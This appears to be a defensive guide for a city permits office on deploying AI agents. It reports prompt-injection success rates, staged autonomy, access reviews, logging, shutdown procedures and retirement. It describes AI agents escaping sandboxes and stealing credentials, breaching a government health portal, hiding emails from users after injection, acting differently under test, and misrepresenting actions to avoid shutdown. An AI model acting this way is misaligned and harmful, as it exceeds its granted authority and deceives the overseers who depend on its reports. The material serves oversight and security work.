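*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Most attacks counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

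In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. Clerks who relied on the permits agent to list the morning's urgent mail could miss a deadline in the same way.

The competition was in some ways easier for attackers than a real office would be, because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But each attack had to work in a single message, whereas an applicant can keep sending messages.

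The clearest comparison of newer models is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 on 0.2% of first attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from any other developer, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and both it and OpenAI have since released newer models.

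OpenAI reported in October that one of those, GPT-6 Sol, had 97.13% robustness against injected text, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. That implies attacks succeed almost 3% of the time. The two companies' tests may differ too much to rank their models. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

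An agency can't rely on such results alone, because the attack success rate also depends on the environment the model runs in. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. The permits office therefore needs results from tests with its own mailbox, tools and settings.

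Testing should also cover exchanges of several emails. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with one message and 24.7% over several. Cisco, which sells security products, typed its attacks directly to the models instead of planting them in documents. Still, an applicant who gets a refusal can rephrase the request and try again, as Cisco's testers did.

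### What a clean test shows

If clerks check 300 of the agent's drafts and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

If each draft independently has a probability *p* of containing a serious error, the chance that *n* drafts are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

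(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors a day this allows, at 240 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 24 |
| 129 | 2.3% | 5.6 |
| 300 | 1% | 2.4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.24 |

Even after 300 drafts without a serious error, the office can't rule out an average of 2.4 a day. If ordinary software sends the acknowledgements and the agent writes only 80 drafts a day, the figure falls to 0.8. Both figures are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower.

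The row for 129 matches a real result reported by The Decoder, in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios in Anthropic's own software. That is an excellent score, but 129 trials without a successful attack can't by themselves rule out a failure rate of 2.3%.

One serious error in 300 drafts would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. The office would naturally correct the agent's instructions and run the same 300 messages again. A second run without serious errors would show only that the correction works on those messages, because the office has adjusted the agent to fit them. To bring the bound back to 1%, the office would need to test the agent on 300 new messages, again with no serious errors.

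The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Three hundred rewordings of one question about drainage plans provide little more evidence than a single trial. For honest mail, the office can nearly meet this assumption by drawing messages at random from the past year.

Attackers choose messages for their chance of causing a failure. They can practise on their own copy of the same product, so the office may never see their failed attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. The number of successful attacks rose steadily with the number of attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

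Attackers don't need access to the office's model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks written for more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones. The agent could fail on nearly every email built from such an attack, even if the 1% bound on its failure rate still held for ordinary mail.

The 3/*n* rule is therefore useful for judging the quality of drafts, but not for showing that the agent is safe from attack. The scripted test is better evidence of safety because it assumes the model has already been hijacked. A fixed rule in the mail system should respond the same way every time, so trying every possible route out of the office a few times is more useful than trying one route 300 times.

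Some models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, flagged possible tests more often than its other recent models did, and that the company says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The permits office can reduce the problem by mixing its test messages with ordinary mail and giving its invented applicants plausible names and addresses.

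### Releasing an agent in stages

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want an agent's autonomy to be raised or lowered based on continuous evaluation, but they don't say how good the results must be. They say methods for evaluating agents' security are still evolving, and small changes in wording can change the results. The thresholds below are invented, and real ones would depend on how much harm an error could do.

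| Stage | What the permits agent may do | Condition for moving to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read messages and open files, then list which file and type of reply each message needs | Clerks find no serious mistake in 300 random messages |
| Drafting | Save drafts, which clerks check and send from their own accounts | Clerks find no serious error in 300 random drafts, judged before editing |
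| Reversible internal changes | Add internal notes to open files | Clerks find no harmful error in 300 random notes, staff successfully undo a batch of them, and clerks catch at least 80% of planted faulty drafts |
| Approved sending | Propose emails and status changes, which take effect only after a clerk approves them | The agent stays at this stage |

The agent has to pass the acceptance tests before the read-only stage, because even an agent that can only read private data can expose it if it has any way to send it out. Status changes belong in the last stage because they need a clerk's approval.

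Each stage should also last at least four weeks. The agent writes 300 drafts in under four days, which may not include a public holiday or a change in the building rules. Staff should also check whether the service has improved. Hurt suggests measuring the service before the agent starts and counting the time employees spend on review. If applicants wait as long as before and clerks spend their mornings correcting drafts, the agent shouldn't be given more authority, however few errors it makes.

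Moving an agent back a stage should be easier than moving it forward. Halloran or Bielak should be able to move it back immediately, without anyone's permission, but moving it forward should require Halloran's request and a signature from the official who accepted the risk. Some moves back can be automatic. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest rules that cut an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. If the permits agent tried to use a tool missing from its registry entry at 3 a.m., the system could make the agent read-only until someone had looked at the log.

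The office should also move the agent back in these cases:

- **An email leaves without approval, or private data reaches the wrong person.** The agent becomes read-only, and the office reruns every acceptance test.
- **Clerks stop catching enough planted errors.** The agent returns to drafting until the office has shortened the queue, even if its own work hasn't changed.
- **The supplier changes the model.** The agent returns to drafting, and clerks check 300 new drafts.
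- **The agent gains a tool or a source of data.** The office reruns the acceptance tests and starts any new task at the read-only stage.

There is a case for returning an agent to drafting after every new model, because behaviour can change a great deal between models, even though newer ones are usually better. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment) in 39% of more than 1,800 test scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. A model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping the sandbox. Changes can also make a model less safe. Researchers cited in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* say that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring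 headline.

Changing a setting can affect an agent's behavior as much as changing its model. In Cisco's tests, turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks spread over several messages from 88.3% to 43.5%. The office should rerun its tests after any change to the model's settings or standing instructions.

The office also needs to be able to restore an earlier version of the agent, and the six cyber agencies recommend keeping versions so that an organisation can return to known good behaviour. When a supplier hosts the model, the office can do this only if the contract requires the supplier to keep the old model available, perhaps for 90 days after a new one arrives. Restoring the old version doesn't undo what the new one did. In its January request for information, NIST was still asking how widely organisations could reverse an agent's unwanted actions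 in practice.

### The authority ladder and the authority statement

In September 2026, Gleb Tsipursky proposed a way to sort agents by what they can do. FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* is an opinion piece, not federal policy, and its author runs a consultancy that helps organisations adopt AI. The ladder has three levels:

1. **Advisory AI** reads approved information and proposes outputs, and a person remains responsible for acting. Agencies can use it widely with ordinary controls.
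2. **Bounded agents** take reversible actions in a tightly limited environment. They need short-lived credentials, least privilege, full logs and clear thresholds for approval.
3. **Consequential agents** can do such things as contact outsiders without review, alter important records or make decisions with legal effects. They need independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, rapid withdrawal of credentials and a tested plan for incidents.

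The ladder's main strength is tying controls to an agent's authority instead of its model's reputation. It would also stop a supplier from calling a product an "assistant" when it can change records. For the permits office, the read-only and drafting stages are at the first level, and the internal-notes stage is at the second.

An agent that sends emails only after human approval is harder to classify. It seems to exceed the second level because an email can't be reversed, but it doesn't clearly reach the third because it contacts no one without review. A status change might count as altering an important record even if a clerk approves it. The office would do better to rate each action separately and rate the agent at the highest of those levels.

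The first level also needs more caution than its name suggests, because an agent that only reads and advises can still leak a file through a web search. "Ordinary" privacy controls may not cover that. Two bounded agents can also be dangerous together, as with the permits agent and the notices agent, and assigning each one a level separately would not account for that risk.

Tsipursky supports the proposal by citing a July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An autonomous agent escaped from a test environment, stole credentials and took about 17,600 actions over several days. The case is a good argument for isolation and short-lived credentials, but weaker evidence for widening authority by stages, because the agent went far beyond any authority anyone had deliberately given it.

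The proposed authority statement would come with every agent an agency buys. It would list the agent's credentials, network reach, rights to run code, access to data, ability to communicate externally, and the actions it can take without a person's approval. Contracting officers and chief information officers would have to approve any increase in the agent's authority.

This statement is the more useful half of the proposal, because a buyer can require it in a contract now. For the permits agent, it would list one account, four network destinations, no right to run code, 900 open files and no way to send mail without a clerk's approval. The administrator can test each line. The statement would add network access and code execution to the registry entry's details, but it wouldn't give the agent's owner, model version or expiry date, so it should supplement the entry rather than replace it.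 An agency shouldn't rely on the supplier's version alone, since the supplier doesn't know what else the agency has connected.

### Whether a good record can justify automatic sending

Suppose the office gets a better model, and clerks find no serious fault in 750 of its drafts, chosen at random. By the 3/*n* rule, its error rate is probably no more than 0.4%. The office now sends an average of 0.32 faulty replies a day out of 80, also 0.4%, even though clerks check them. The new agent's unchecked replies would therefore probably be at least as accurate as the checked ones are now, and auto-approval would save the office two hours of work a day. For ordinary errors, this is a strong case for turning it on.

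It doesn't cover attacks, though. Suppose the new model resisted injection as well as Opus 5, with a 0.2% chance of failure per attempt. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 350 emails would still have about an even chance of success. In the July benchmark, repeated attempts helped the attacker somewhat less than independence would predict, but emails are free, so an attacker can keep sending them. A leaked site plan also does a different kind of harm from a wrong answer about a form, so the office can't offset one against the other.

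Hurt expects some decisions to still need human approval even when an agent can carry out the technical steps. Tsipursky's third level would let an agent contact outsiders without review if it passed an independent evaluation and had the other safeguards. For the permits agent, that evaluation would have to show that private data can't leak even when the model is hijacked, which even a long record of good replies can't show.

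The office could instead change what the agent can access. A separate agent could answer general questions without access to permit files, and start each message with no memory of earlier ones, so it would have no private data to leak. But if it wrote its own replies, an attacker could fake a resident's address as the sender and make the agent send that resident a fraudulent message from the city's real account. The agent should therefore only choose from a list of approved texts, and a program should insert the chosen text into the reply.

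With those limits, Halloran could reasonably turn on auto-approval for that agent after 3,000 correct choices. That record means the error rate for ordinary mail is probably below 0.1%, and the worst a hijacked agent could do is send someone the wrong opening hours. The agent that reads permit files would still need a clerk's approval.

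## Reviewing, stopping and retiring agents

An agent that passed every test at launch can become dangerous as staff connect new tools to it, colleagues leave, and the systems around it change. The agency therefore has to keep checking what the agent can access, be able to stop it quickly, and clear up what it leaves behind when its work ends.

### How access grows unnoticed

Larry Kovalsky of the security company Netskope calls the gradual growth of an agent's access "authority drift" and describes three ways it happens. An agent can inherit the access of a system it connects to. A developer can connect it to a new tool to solve an immediate problem. Staff may also grant broad access for convenience and never revisit it once the agent works.

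Suppose the permits agent launches with access to the 900 open files, and then this happens (the events and figures are invented):

| Weeks after launch | Change | Cause | What the agent can now reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The administrator adds the agent's account to the "permits staff" group so that it can read a fee table | Convenience | 900 files and the fee table |
| 6 | The enforcement team shares 350 case files with that group | Inheritance | 1,250 files |
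| 9 | A developer connects a search tool that covers 4,000 closed files | Integration | 5,250 files |
| 11 | The administrator gives the agent the database's "editor" role for a weekend migration and forgets to remove it | Convenience | 5,250 files, with the power to edit all 900 open ones |

Each change had a sensible reason. The enforcement team probably didn't know that the group included an agent. But the agent can now read almost six times as many files as Halloran approved, including enforcement cases, which its registry entry rules out. A reviewer checking each change separately could have approved them all, so a review has to compare the agent's total access with its registry entry.

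### A review schedule

The permits office could use four kinds of review, each of which catches something the others miss:

| Interval | Who does it | What they check | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Monitoring software, which alerts the duty officer | Unknown tools, changed permissions, work outside the agent's hours, bursts of refused requests | The agent becomes read-only |
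| Monthly | Technical administrator | Permissions the agent hasn't used, actions that systems refused, differences from the registry | The system suspends unused permissions |
| Quarterly | Owner | Whether the agent's task still justifies each permission | Permissions without a justification lapse |
| Yearly | The official who accepted the risk, with a reviewer from outside the office | Whether the agent should still exist, and whether its legal, privacy and security approvals still fit | The agent's account expires |

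The review intervals balance staff time against how long an unwanted permission stays in place. If an unwanted permission is equally likely to appear on any day, a quarterly review leaves it in place for about 45 days on average and 90 at most. A monthly review reduces the average to 15 days. A yearly review would leave it for six months on average, which is far too long for access to enforcement files, but a yearly review is reasonable for checking whether the city still needs the agent. The permits agent's first expiry date falls less than a year after launch because the agent is new.

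Alerts can catch a changed permission within minutes, but only if staff read them. Kovalsky warns that alert fatigue can defeat this monitoring within a quarter if the alerts aren't selective. The office could start with four alerts, including one for 20 refused requests within ten minutes (an invented threshold), and drop any that never lead to action.

Official guidance gives little help in deciding how often to review agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to audit changes in agents' identities and privileges "regularly", and to compare the registry with the live agents "periodically", but define neither word. NIST's AC-2 control requires account reviews but lets each agency choose how often. The federal AI inventory is yearly, but it isn't an access review. The monthly and quarterly intervals above are therefore a judgement, and an agency should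 check whether its own security plan or a supplier's contract requires shorter ones.

Kovalsky objects to relying on scheduled reviews at all, because an inventory taken at launch is almost useless for judging an agent's risk three months later. An agency also needs a continuously updated map of what each agent can reach and a way to reduce access between reviews. Netskope sells security products for this, but the objection holds for the permits office in the example, where most of the growth in the agent's access happened between two quarterly reviews. Scheduled reviews are still useful because software can detect that the agent gained access to enforcement files but can't decide whether it should have.

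Some events should lead to a review immediately:

- **A new tool.** The administrator checks what the agent could do by combining it with the tools it already has.
- **A new model.** A more capable model may use permissions that the old one ignored, so the office should remove idle permissions before the change.
- **A new data source.** The owner checks whose information it contains and who else can write to it.
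- **A new owner.** The new owner justifies the access afresh instead of adopting the previous owner's reasons.
- **An incident.** The review covers every agent with similar access, including those that did nothing wrong.

The office shouldn't depend on someone remembering this list. The personnel system can notify the registry when an owner moves, and the identity system can notify it when a group that includes an agent gains new access.

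### Making removal the default

Many access reviews are emails asking the owner to confirm a list of permissions. Suppose Halloran receives one with 12 entries, such as "PERM_DB_EDIT_02", and a button marked "confirm all". Halloran doesn't know what the codes mean or whether the agent has used the permissions. If Halloran removes one that the agent needs, the service may fail the next morning, and the cause will be obvious to everyone. Keeping an unnecessary permission has no visible effect until something goes wrong, perhaps years later. Research on approval fatigue suggests that most people in that position would click the button.

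In a better review, a permission lapses by default unless the owner gives a reason to keep it. The screen describes each permission in ordinary words and shows how many times the agent used it in the past 90 days, along with the date and origin of the grant. Halloran might see "Can edit any field in 900 open permit files. Used 0 times. Added for a weekend migration." To keep that permission, Halloran must name a step in the agent's task that requires it.

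Frequent use alone doesn't justify keeping a permission. An agent may use one constantly because it works in a needlessly intrusive way, or because its task has grown without approval. The agent might use the 350 enforcement files heavily for that reason, and Halloran should still remove its access to them.

Default removal will sometimes disrupt a working agent. If a busy owner misses the deadline, the agent could lose a permission it uses every night. The office can warn the owner and deputy two weeks ahead, and suspend permissions for 30 days before deleting them so that the administrator can restore one within minutes. An occasional morning of disruption is acceptable for an agent that drafts letters, but an agent that routes emergency calls would need a stricter process, in which the owner's manager has to decide before a permission lapses.

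An auditor can test the reviews by giving an agent a harmless permission it doesn't need and checking whether its owner removes it at the next quarterly review. The auditor can also count removals. If the city's 18 agents went through 72 quarterly reviews in a year and no owner removed anything, the owners were probably confirming permissions without checking them.

### What to log

Reviews and investigations both depend on knowing what the agent did. The log should have at least seven fields for every action. This is how it might record the email about file 4471's missing drainage plan (the details are invented):

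| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | PA-0007, running the model release of 14 October 2026 | Which agent and version acted |
| Person represented | None, because this was the overnight run | Whether a user had asked for the work |
| Request | The applicant's message, number 88213 | What prompted the action, including any injected text |
| Data used | The document checklist for file 4471 | What the agent relied on and could have leaked |
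| Action | Send one email to the applicant and the architect | What the agent tried to do |
| Approver | Dana Okafor, 9.05 a.m., with the digest of the approved text | Who accepted the action, and exactly what they accepted |
| Result | The mail server accepted the email at 9.06 a.m. | Whether the action took effect |

The log should also record refused requests, because a hijacked agent may have several requests refused before one is allowed. Each entry should also include the time and the token's identifier, so that staff can later find everything the agent did with a stolen credential.

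The agent must not be able to change these entries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents in environments with no write access to logs. The mail server, permit database and approval service should therefore write the entries themselves and send them to a separate system, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones. If each entry includes a digest of the one before, removing an entry will leave a digest that doesn't match the entry before it. The agencies also suggest comparing agents' own reports with system logs. If the permits agent reports that it read one file but the database recorded 40, somebody should find out why.

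At 1,600 actions a night, the log will grow by 584,000 entries a year, which nobody will read in full. The office needs a few saved searches, such as every action on one applicant's file or every request the database refused last month. If the log includes whole emails and site plans, it will also become sensitive itself. The office can log references to them instead and keep the full documents where only investigators can open them.

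### The Services Australia case

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has confirmed that an OpenAI agent breached Services Australia's statistics portal in June 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI was running the agent internally, so the agent had no account or owner at Services Australia and no entry in any Australian registry.

The most detailed account comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) set them out as a timeline. The agent was researching medical spending between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June. After failing to get non-public data from one public body, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that Services Australia runs for the country's public health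 insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data there.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Staff found the email during a daily check at 2.12 p.m. the next day, and confirmed a vulnerability on 15 September.

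By the Australian dates, the breach went unnoticed for about 54 days, OpenAI took another 29 to report it, and the email then spent only a day and a half in the agency's inbox. Much of the criticism still concerned the email. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the public service, admitted the agency could manage the inbox better. (The 84 days run from 18 June, the date in most early reports.) Services Australia could have saved up to 12 weeks by detecting the intrusion itself. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it.

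The agent's actions are less certain than their timing. A day after the announcement, Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived copies of the portal's code directed visitors to an endpoint that required no login. If so, the agent may have followed a route that the website provided. But in an email to the agency that later became public, OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of internal program files and had created a small test file. An open endpoint might explain how the agent got in, but following a link wouldn't normally create a file on a server.

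The agent's activity logs would help settle this, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when Martin wrote. In SC Media's *Was the Australia health portal incident a misconfiguration error?*, Arti Raman of the software company Portal26 doubts that most organisations could show, within hours, what their agent requested, what it received and what task it was doing. Once a year, the permits office could choose a random action from six months earlier and time how long staff take to establish all three.

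The government also had to change its early account of the other websites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles first described interactions with three other Australian bodies as entirely normal. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and retrieved configuration details and aggregate statistics. A government without adequate records of its own has to revise its account whenever the supplier does. McMullen argues for this reason that governments need an audit trail they can verify without relying on the agent or its supplier.

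The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Marles called the impact relatively minor. The case is weak evidence about how an agency's own agents behave, because it involved an internal model without the usual safeguards of a public product. It is better evidence that an agency's systems have to detect outside agents as well as its own, and a registry can't help with the outside ones.

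OpenAI has since told an Australian parliamentary committee that it now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the company said this monitoring let it notify the state of New South Wales of another case of improper access within 48 hours.

Infobae also reports that Australia will make AI companies disclose such incidents immediately. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), however, the government's review only asks officials to consider reporting deadlines. The government accepted every recommendation, but the review creates no duty or start date. For now, an agency that wants prompt notice from its suppliers should put a deadline in the contract, with the phone number of someone on duty all night.

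### How much agencies can see

Surveys suggest many organisations would struggle to reconstruct what an agent did. In May 2026, the research firm Market Connections surveyed 275 IT and security leaders in US federal civilian and defence agencies. Kovalsky reports that only 24% said their agency had high or complete visibility into AI systems' interactions through programming interfaces, which agents use to act. Just 11% had fully integrated AI into their zero trust architecture, a security approach that checks each request, even those from inside the network. But 78% agreed that agencies should manage AI agents and tools under that approach.

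Netskope, where Kovalsky works, sponsored the survey and had an interest in finding a gap that its products could fill. The figures are also leaders' opinions of their own agencies. Nobody tested whether the 24% could trace an agent's actions, and some of the other 76% may have few agents to watch.

A bulletin from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency found that 44% of organisations surveyed had minimal or no visibility into AI agents' activity, according to FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*. That article is an opinion piece by Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, and it gives neither the number of organisations surveyed nor who paid for the survey. It also doesn't establish that they were government bodies, so the 44% can't be treated as a share of federal agencies.

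The two figures can't show a trend, because the surveys asked different people different questions. Together they make it plausible that poor visibility is common. An agency can better judge its own visibility by picking one agent and trying to list everything it did on one recent day.

### Stopping an agent

Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate told a conference on 2 December that one of the main gaps in current deployments is the inability to disable compromised agents quickly, MeriTalk reports. A message telling the agent to stop is not enough, because a hijacked model may ignore it, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. The stop has to work through the systems around the agent, in this order:

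1. **Block new runs.** The administrator switches off the timer and the trigger for new mail, and disables the agent's account in the identity system. If staff cancelled the tokens first, the next run could simply obtain new ones.
2. **Revoke tokens.** The token service cancels the agent's access and refresh tokens. Staff also replace any fixed key that a proxy uses for the agent, and ask the supplier to cancel the tokens it holds.
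3. **Cancel queued actions.** The approval service withdraws unsent emails, including approved ones, and the database drops status changes that it hasn't yet applied.
4. **Stop sub-agents.** Staff find every agent to which this one has passed work, such as the drawings agent, and stop those tasks too.
5. **Preserve evidence.** Before anyone restarts or wipes the machine, staff copy the agent's memory, instructions, settings and logs, and note the model version.

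One command should start the first four steps together, because an agent can do a lot of damage while an official looks up the steps. Saving evidence comes last so that it doesn't delay the stop, but the command must not delete anything. Shutting down the machine can erase its working memory, so it's better to cut the network connection and leave the machine running until somebody has copied the memory.

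The second step may not take effect immediately. Some systems check only a token's signature and expiry date, and don't ask the token service whether someone has cancelled it. They will accept a cancelled token until it expires:

further actions = actions per minute × minutes of validity left

An agent that takes five actions a minute can take 300 more after shutdown if its token stays valid for 60 minutes, or 25 if the token stays valid for five. The permits agent takes almost nine a minute if it spreads its 1,600 actions evenly over the three hours from 2 a.m. to 5 a.m., so it could take 533 more actions in 60 minutes or 44 in five.

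These are worst cases, in which the agent received its token just before the shutdown. On average, half the token's life would remain. If the duty officer also needs 20 minutes to wake up, read the alert and press the button, the agent that takes five actions a minute takes another 100 actions before the shutdown begins. The worst-case total is then 125 actions with the short token and 400 with the long one.

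For the most dangerous actions, a receiving system can check with the token service every time, which removes the delay but adds a little traffic. McMullen's standard is that an agency should be able to withdraw authority in one place and have every system refuse it at once. The mail system and permit database could both meet this standard at 1,600 requests a night, though a 20-year-old database may need the policy check in front of it.

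An automatic stop removes the 20 minutes. Appgate is developing a "kill switch" that would detect when an agent departs from its normal behaviour and quarantine it. The risk is a false alarm, and Pillai suggested that organisations could keep people involved for mission-critical systems. In the permits office, an automatic stop is worth having because a false alarm would lose only one night's drafts. If an agent helped to dispatch ambulances, stopping it by mistake could be worse than leaving it running for a few minutes while a person checked it.

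Staff should practise stopping the agent at least once a quarter. The administrator starts a long, harmless run on test files, somebody else presses the stop button without warning, and both count the actions that appear in the database's log afterwards. If the agent's access tokens last five minutes, the log should show no actions more than five minutes after the stop. The office also needs a way to do the work by hand the next morning, or staff will hesitate to stop an agent that 400 people a day rely on. Restarting the agent should require new credentials and a signature from the official who accepted the risk.

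### Authority that outlives revocation

Cancelling an agent's access may not end everything the agent started. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can continue after the agent that started it changes its plan, and that stored results can remain after access to their source ends. A program may also retry an operation because it has no confirmation that the first attempt worked. If the permits agent stops halfway through sending a batch of approved reminders, an automatic retry could send some of them again.

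Deciding what should stop can also be hard. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules an authorised data export before the organisation revokes the access it had granted to the agent's manager. If the agent's authority came only through the manager, the export must not go ahead. If the organisation had also granted the access to the agent directly, the export is still valid. Before the revocation, a list of current permissions looks the same in both cases.

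Similarly, the drawings agent may have access to file 4471 only because the permits agent delegated it, or it may also have a grant from the city's engineering department. An administrator who sees only "drawings agent: read" can't tell whether shutting down the permits agent should end that access.

The researchers prove that the number of hidden differences grows very quickly. Imagine a chain in which the organisation grants access to the first agent, the first grants it to the second, and so on through *N* agents. A direct grant that skips ahead in the chain gives nobody new access today. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible grants of this kind, and each may or may not exist, so the number of arrangements with identical current access is at least

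2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

For ten agents, there are 2^45, or about 35 trillion, possible arrangements of grants. Any two of them would lead to different results after some future set of revocations. Only 45 yes-or-no entries are needed to tell the arrangements apart, so storage isn't an obstacle. But the system has to record every grant, including those that seem redundant at the time.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could work out which authority remained. Each test paired two cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers, and a model had to get both right. Given a short extract of the history, four open-weight models got at most 2 of 16 pairs right. When a trusted system also supplied the correct decision, they got 15 or 16 right. The low scores partly reflect the test design, because short extracts can omit the detail that matters. In a related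 test with GPT-5.6, the two extracts in each pair were identical. But models also gave wrong answers from records that contained enough information, so an agency shouldn't ask an agent whether it still has permission. Instead, the database should check a record of grants that the agent can't edit.

Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that applies a rule of this kind. When someone revokes one grant, an agent that several others share keeps its access as long as at least one independent grant remains. This suits planned changes, such as a manager's departure. In an emergency, the permits office should stop everything the agent started, whatever other grants exist, and restore the legitimate work afterwards. A delayed drawing check is easy to repair, and staff should not have to trace chains of authority while an agent leaks files.

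### Retiring an agent

An agent may be retired because a better one replaces it, its task ends or nobody will own it any longer. Deleting the program leaves most of the risk in place, because the agent's account, keys and stored data may still exist with nobody watching them.

Before deleting an agent, the office should find out who and what depends on it, since deletion is hard to reverse. The log shows which people and programs use its output. The clerks may rely on its morning list of urgent mail, and the notices agent may read the notes it writes. Some dependents won't appear in any log, such as a page on the city's website that promises applicants a reply the next working day. Halloran can announce the date and switch the agent off for two weeks without deleting anything, because someone who needs it will probably complain within that time. Two weeks won't reveal a task that runs only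 at the end of the year, so the office should also search the registry and the clerks' written procedures.

The administrator then disables the account in the central identity system and in any other system that has its own list of users, as the permit database may. The administrator should also remove the account's group memberships, mailbox permissions and network rules. If the office keeps an unused "permits-mail-agent" role, someone will eventually give it to another agent, along with all the role's access. A replacement agent should have its own task list and account, even if it does nearly the same job.

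Credentials need a separate search, because disabling an account doesn't always cancel them. The administrator looks for refresh tokens, keys in the proxy, certificates, copies in configuration files and backups, and tokens that the supplier holds. The theft of Drift's tokens shows the risk of missing one. An agent that nobody uses any more can still have a working key to the agency's data, and a thief can use that key without disrupting anyone's work.

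Revoking an agent's access to the permit database does not delete the agent's memory. That memory may include summaries of applicants' letters, an index of permit files or earlier conversations, some of them on the supplier's servers. The office should first identify what it must keep as public records, then delete the rest and get written confirmation from the supplier, including a date for the removal of backups. It should not pass the old memory to a replacement agent without checking it, because it could still contain an injected instruction from last year.

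The records that remain usually include the agent's logs, the approvals, the registry entry and its history, the risk acceptance and the test results. The office must keep them for as long as its records schedule requires, even after the agent is retired. An applicant may challenge a permit decision two years later, when the supplier's contract has ended and Halloran has moved on. The office should therefore export the records in a format it can read without the supplier's software, and name an official to answer questions about them. The registry entry stays, marked as retired, with the date and the name of whoever confirmed the work.

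Retiring an agent may also require retiring old systems that it used. The Australian portal was a legacy system, and after the breach Gallagher asked for its data to be moved to the government's better-protected platform. The permits office might have built a special interface so that its agent could reach the permit database. If no other program uses that interface, the administrator should remove it, because someone else's agent may find it.

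Thirty days after an agent stops, someone other than the administrator should try its old keys and search every system for its account. Each attempt to use a key should fail and raise an alert. If a key still works, the office should treat it as an incident and check the logs for any use since the agent stopped.
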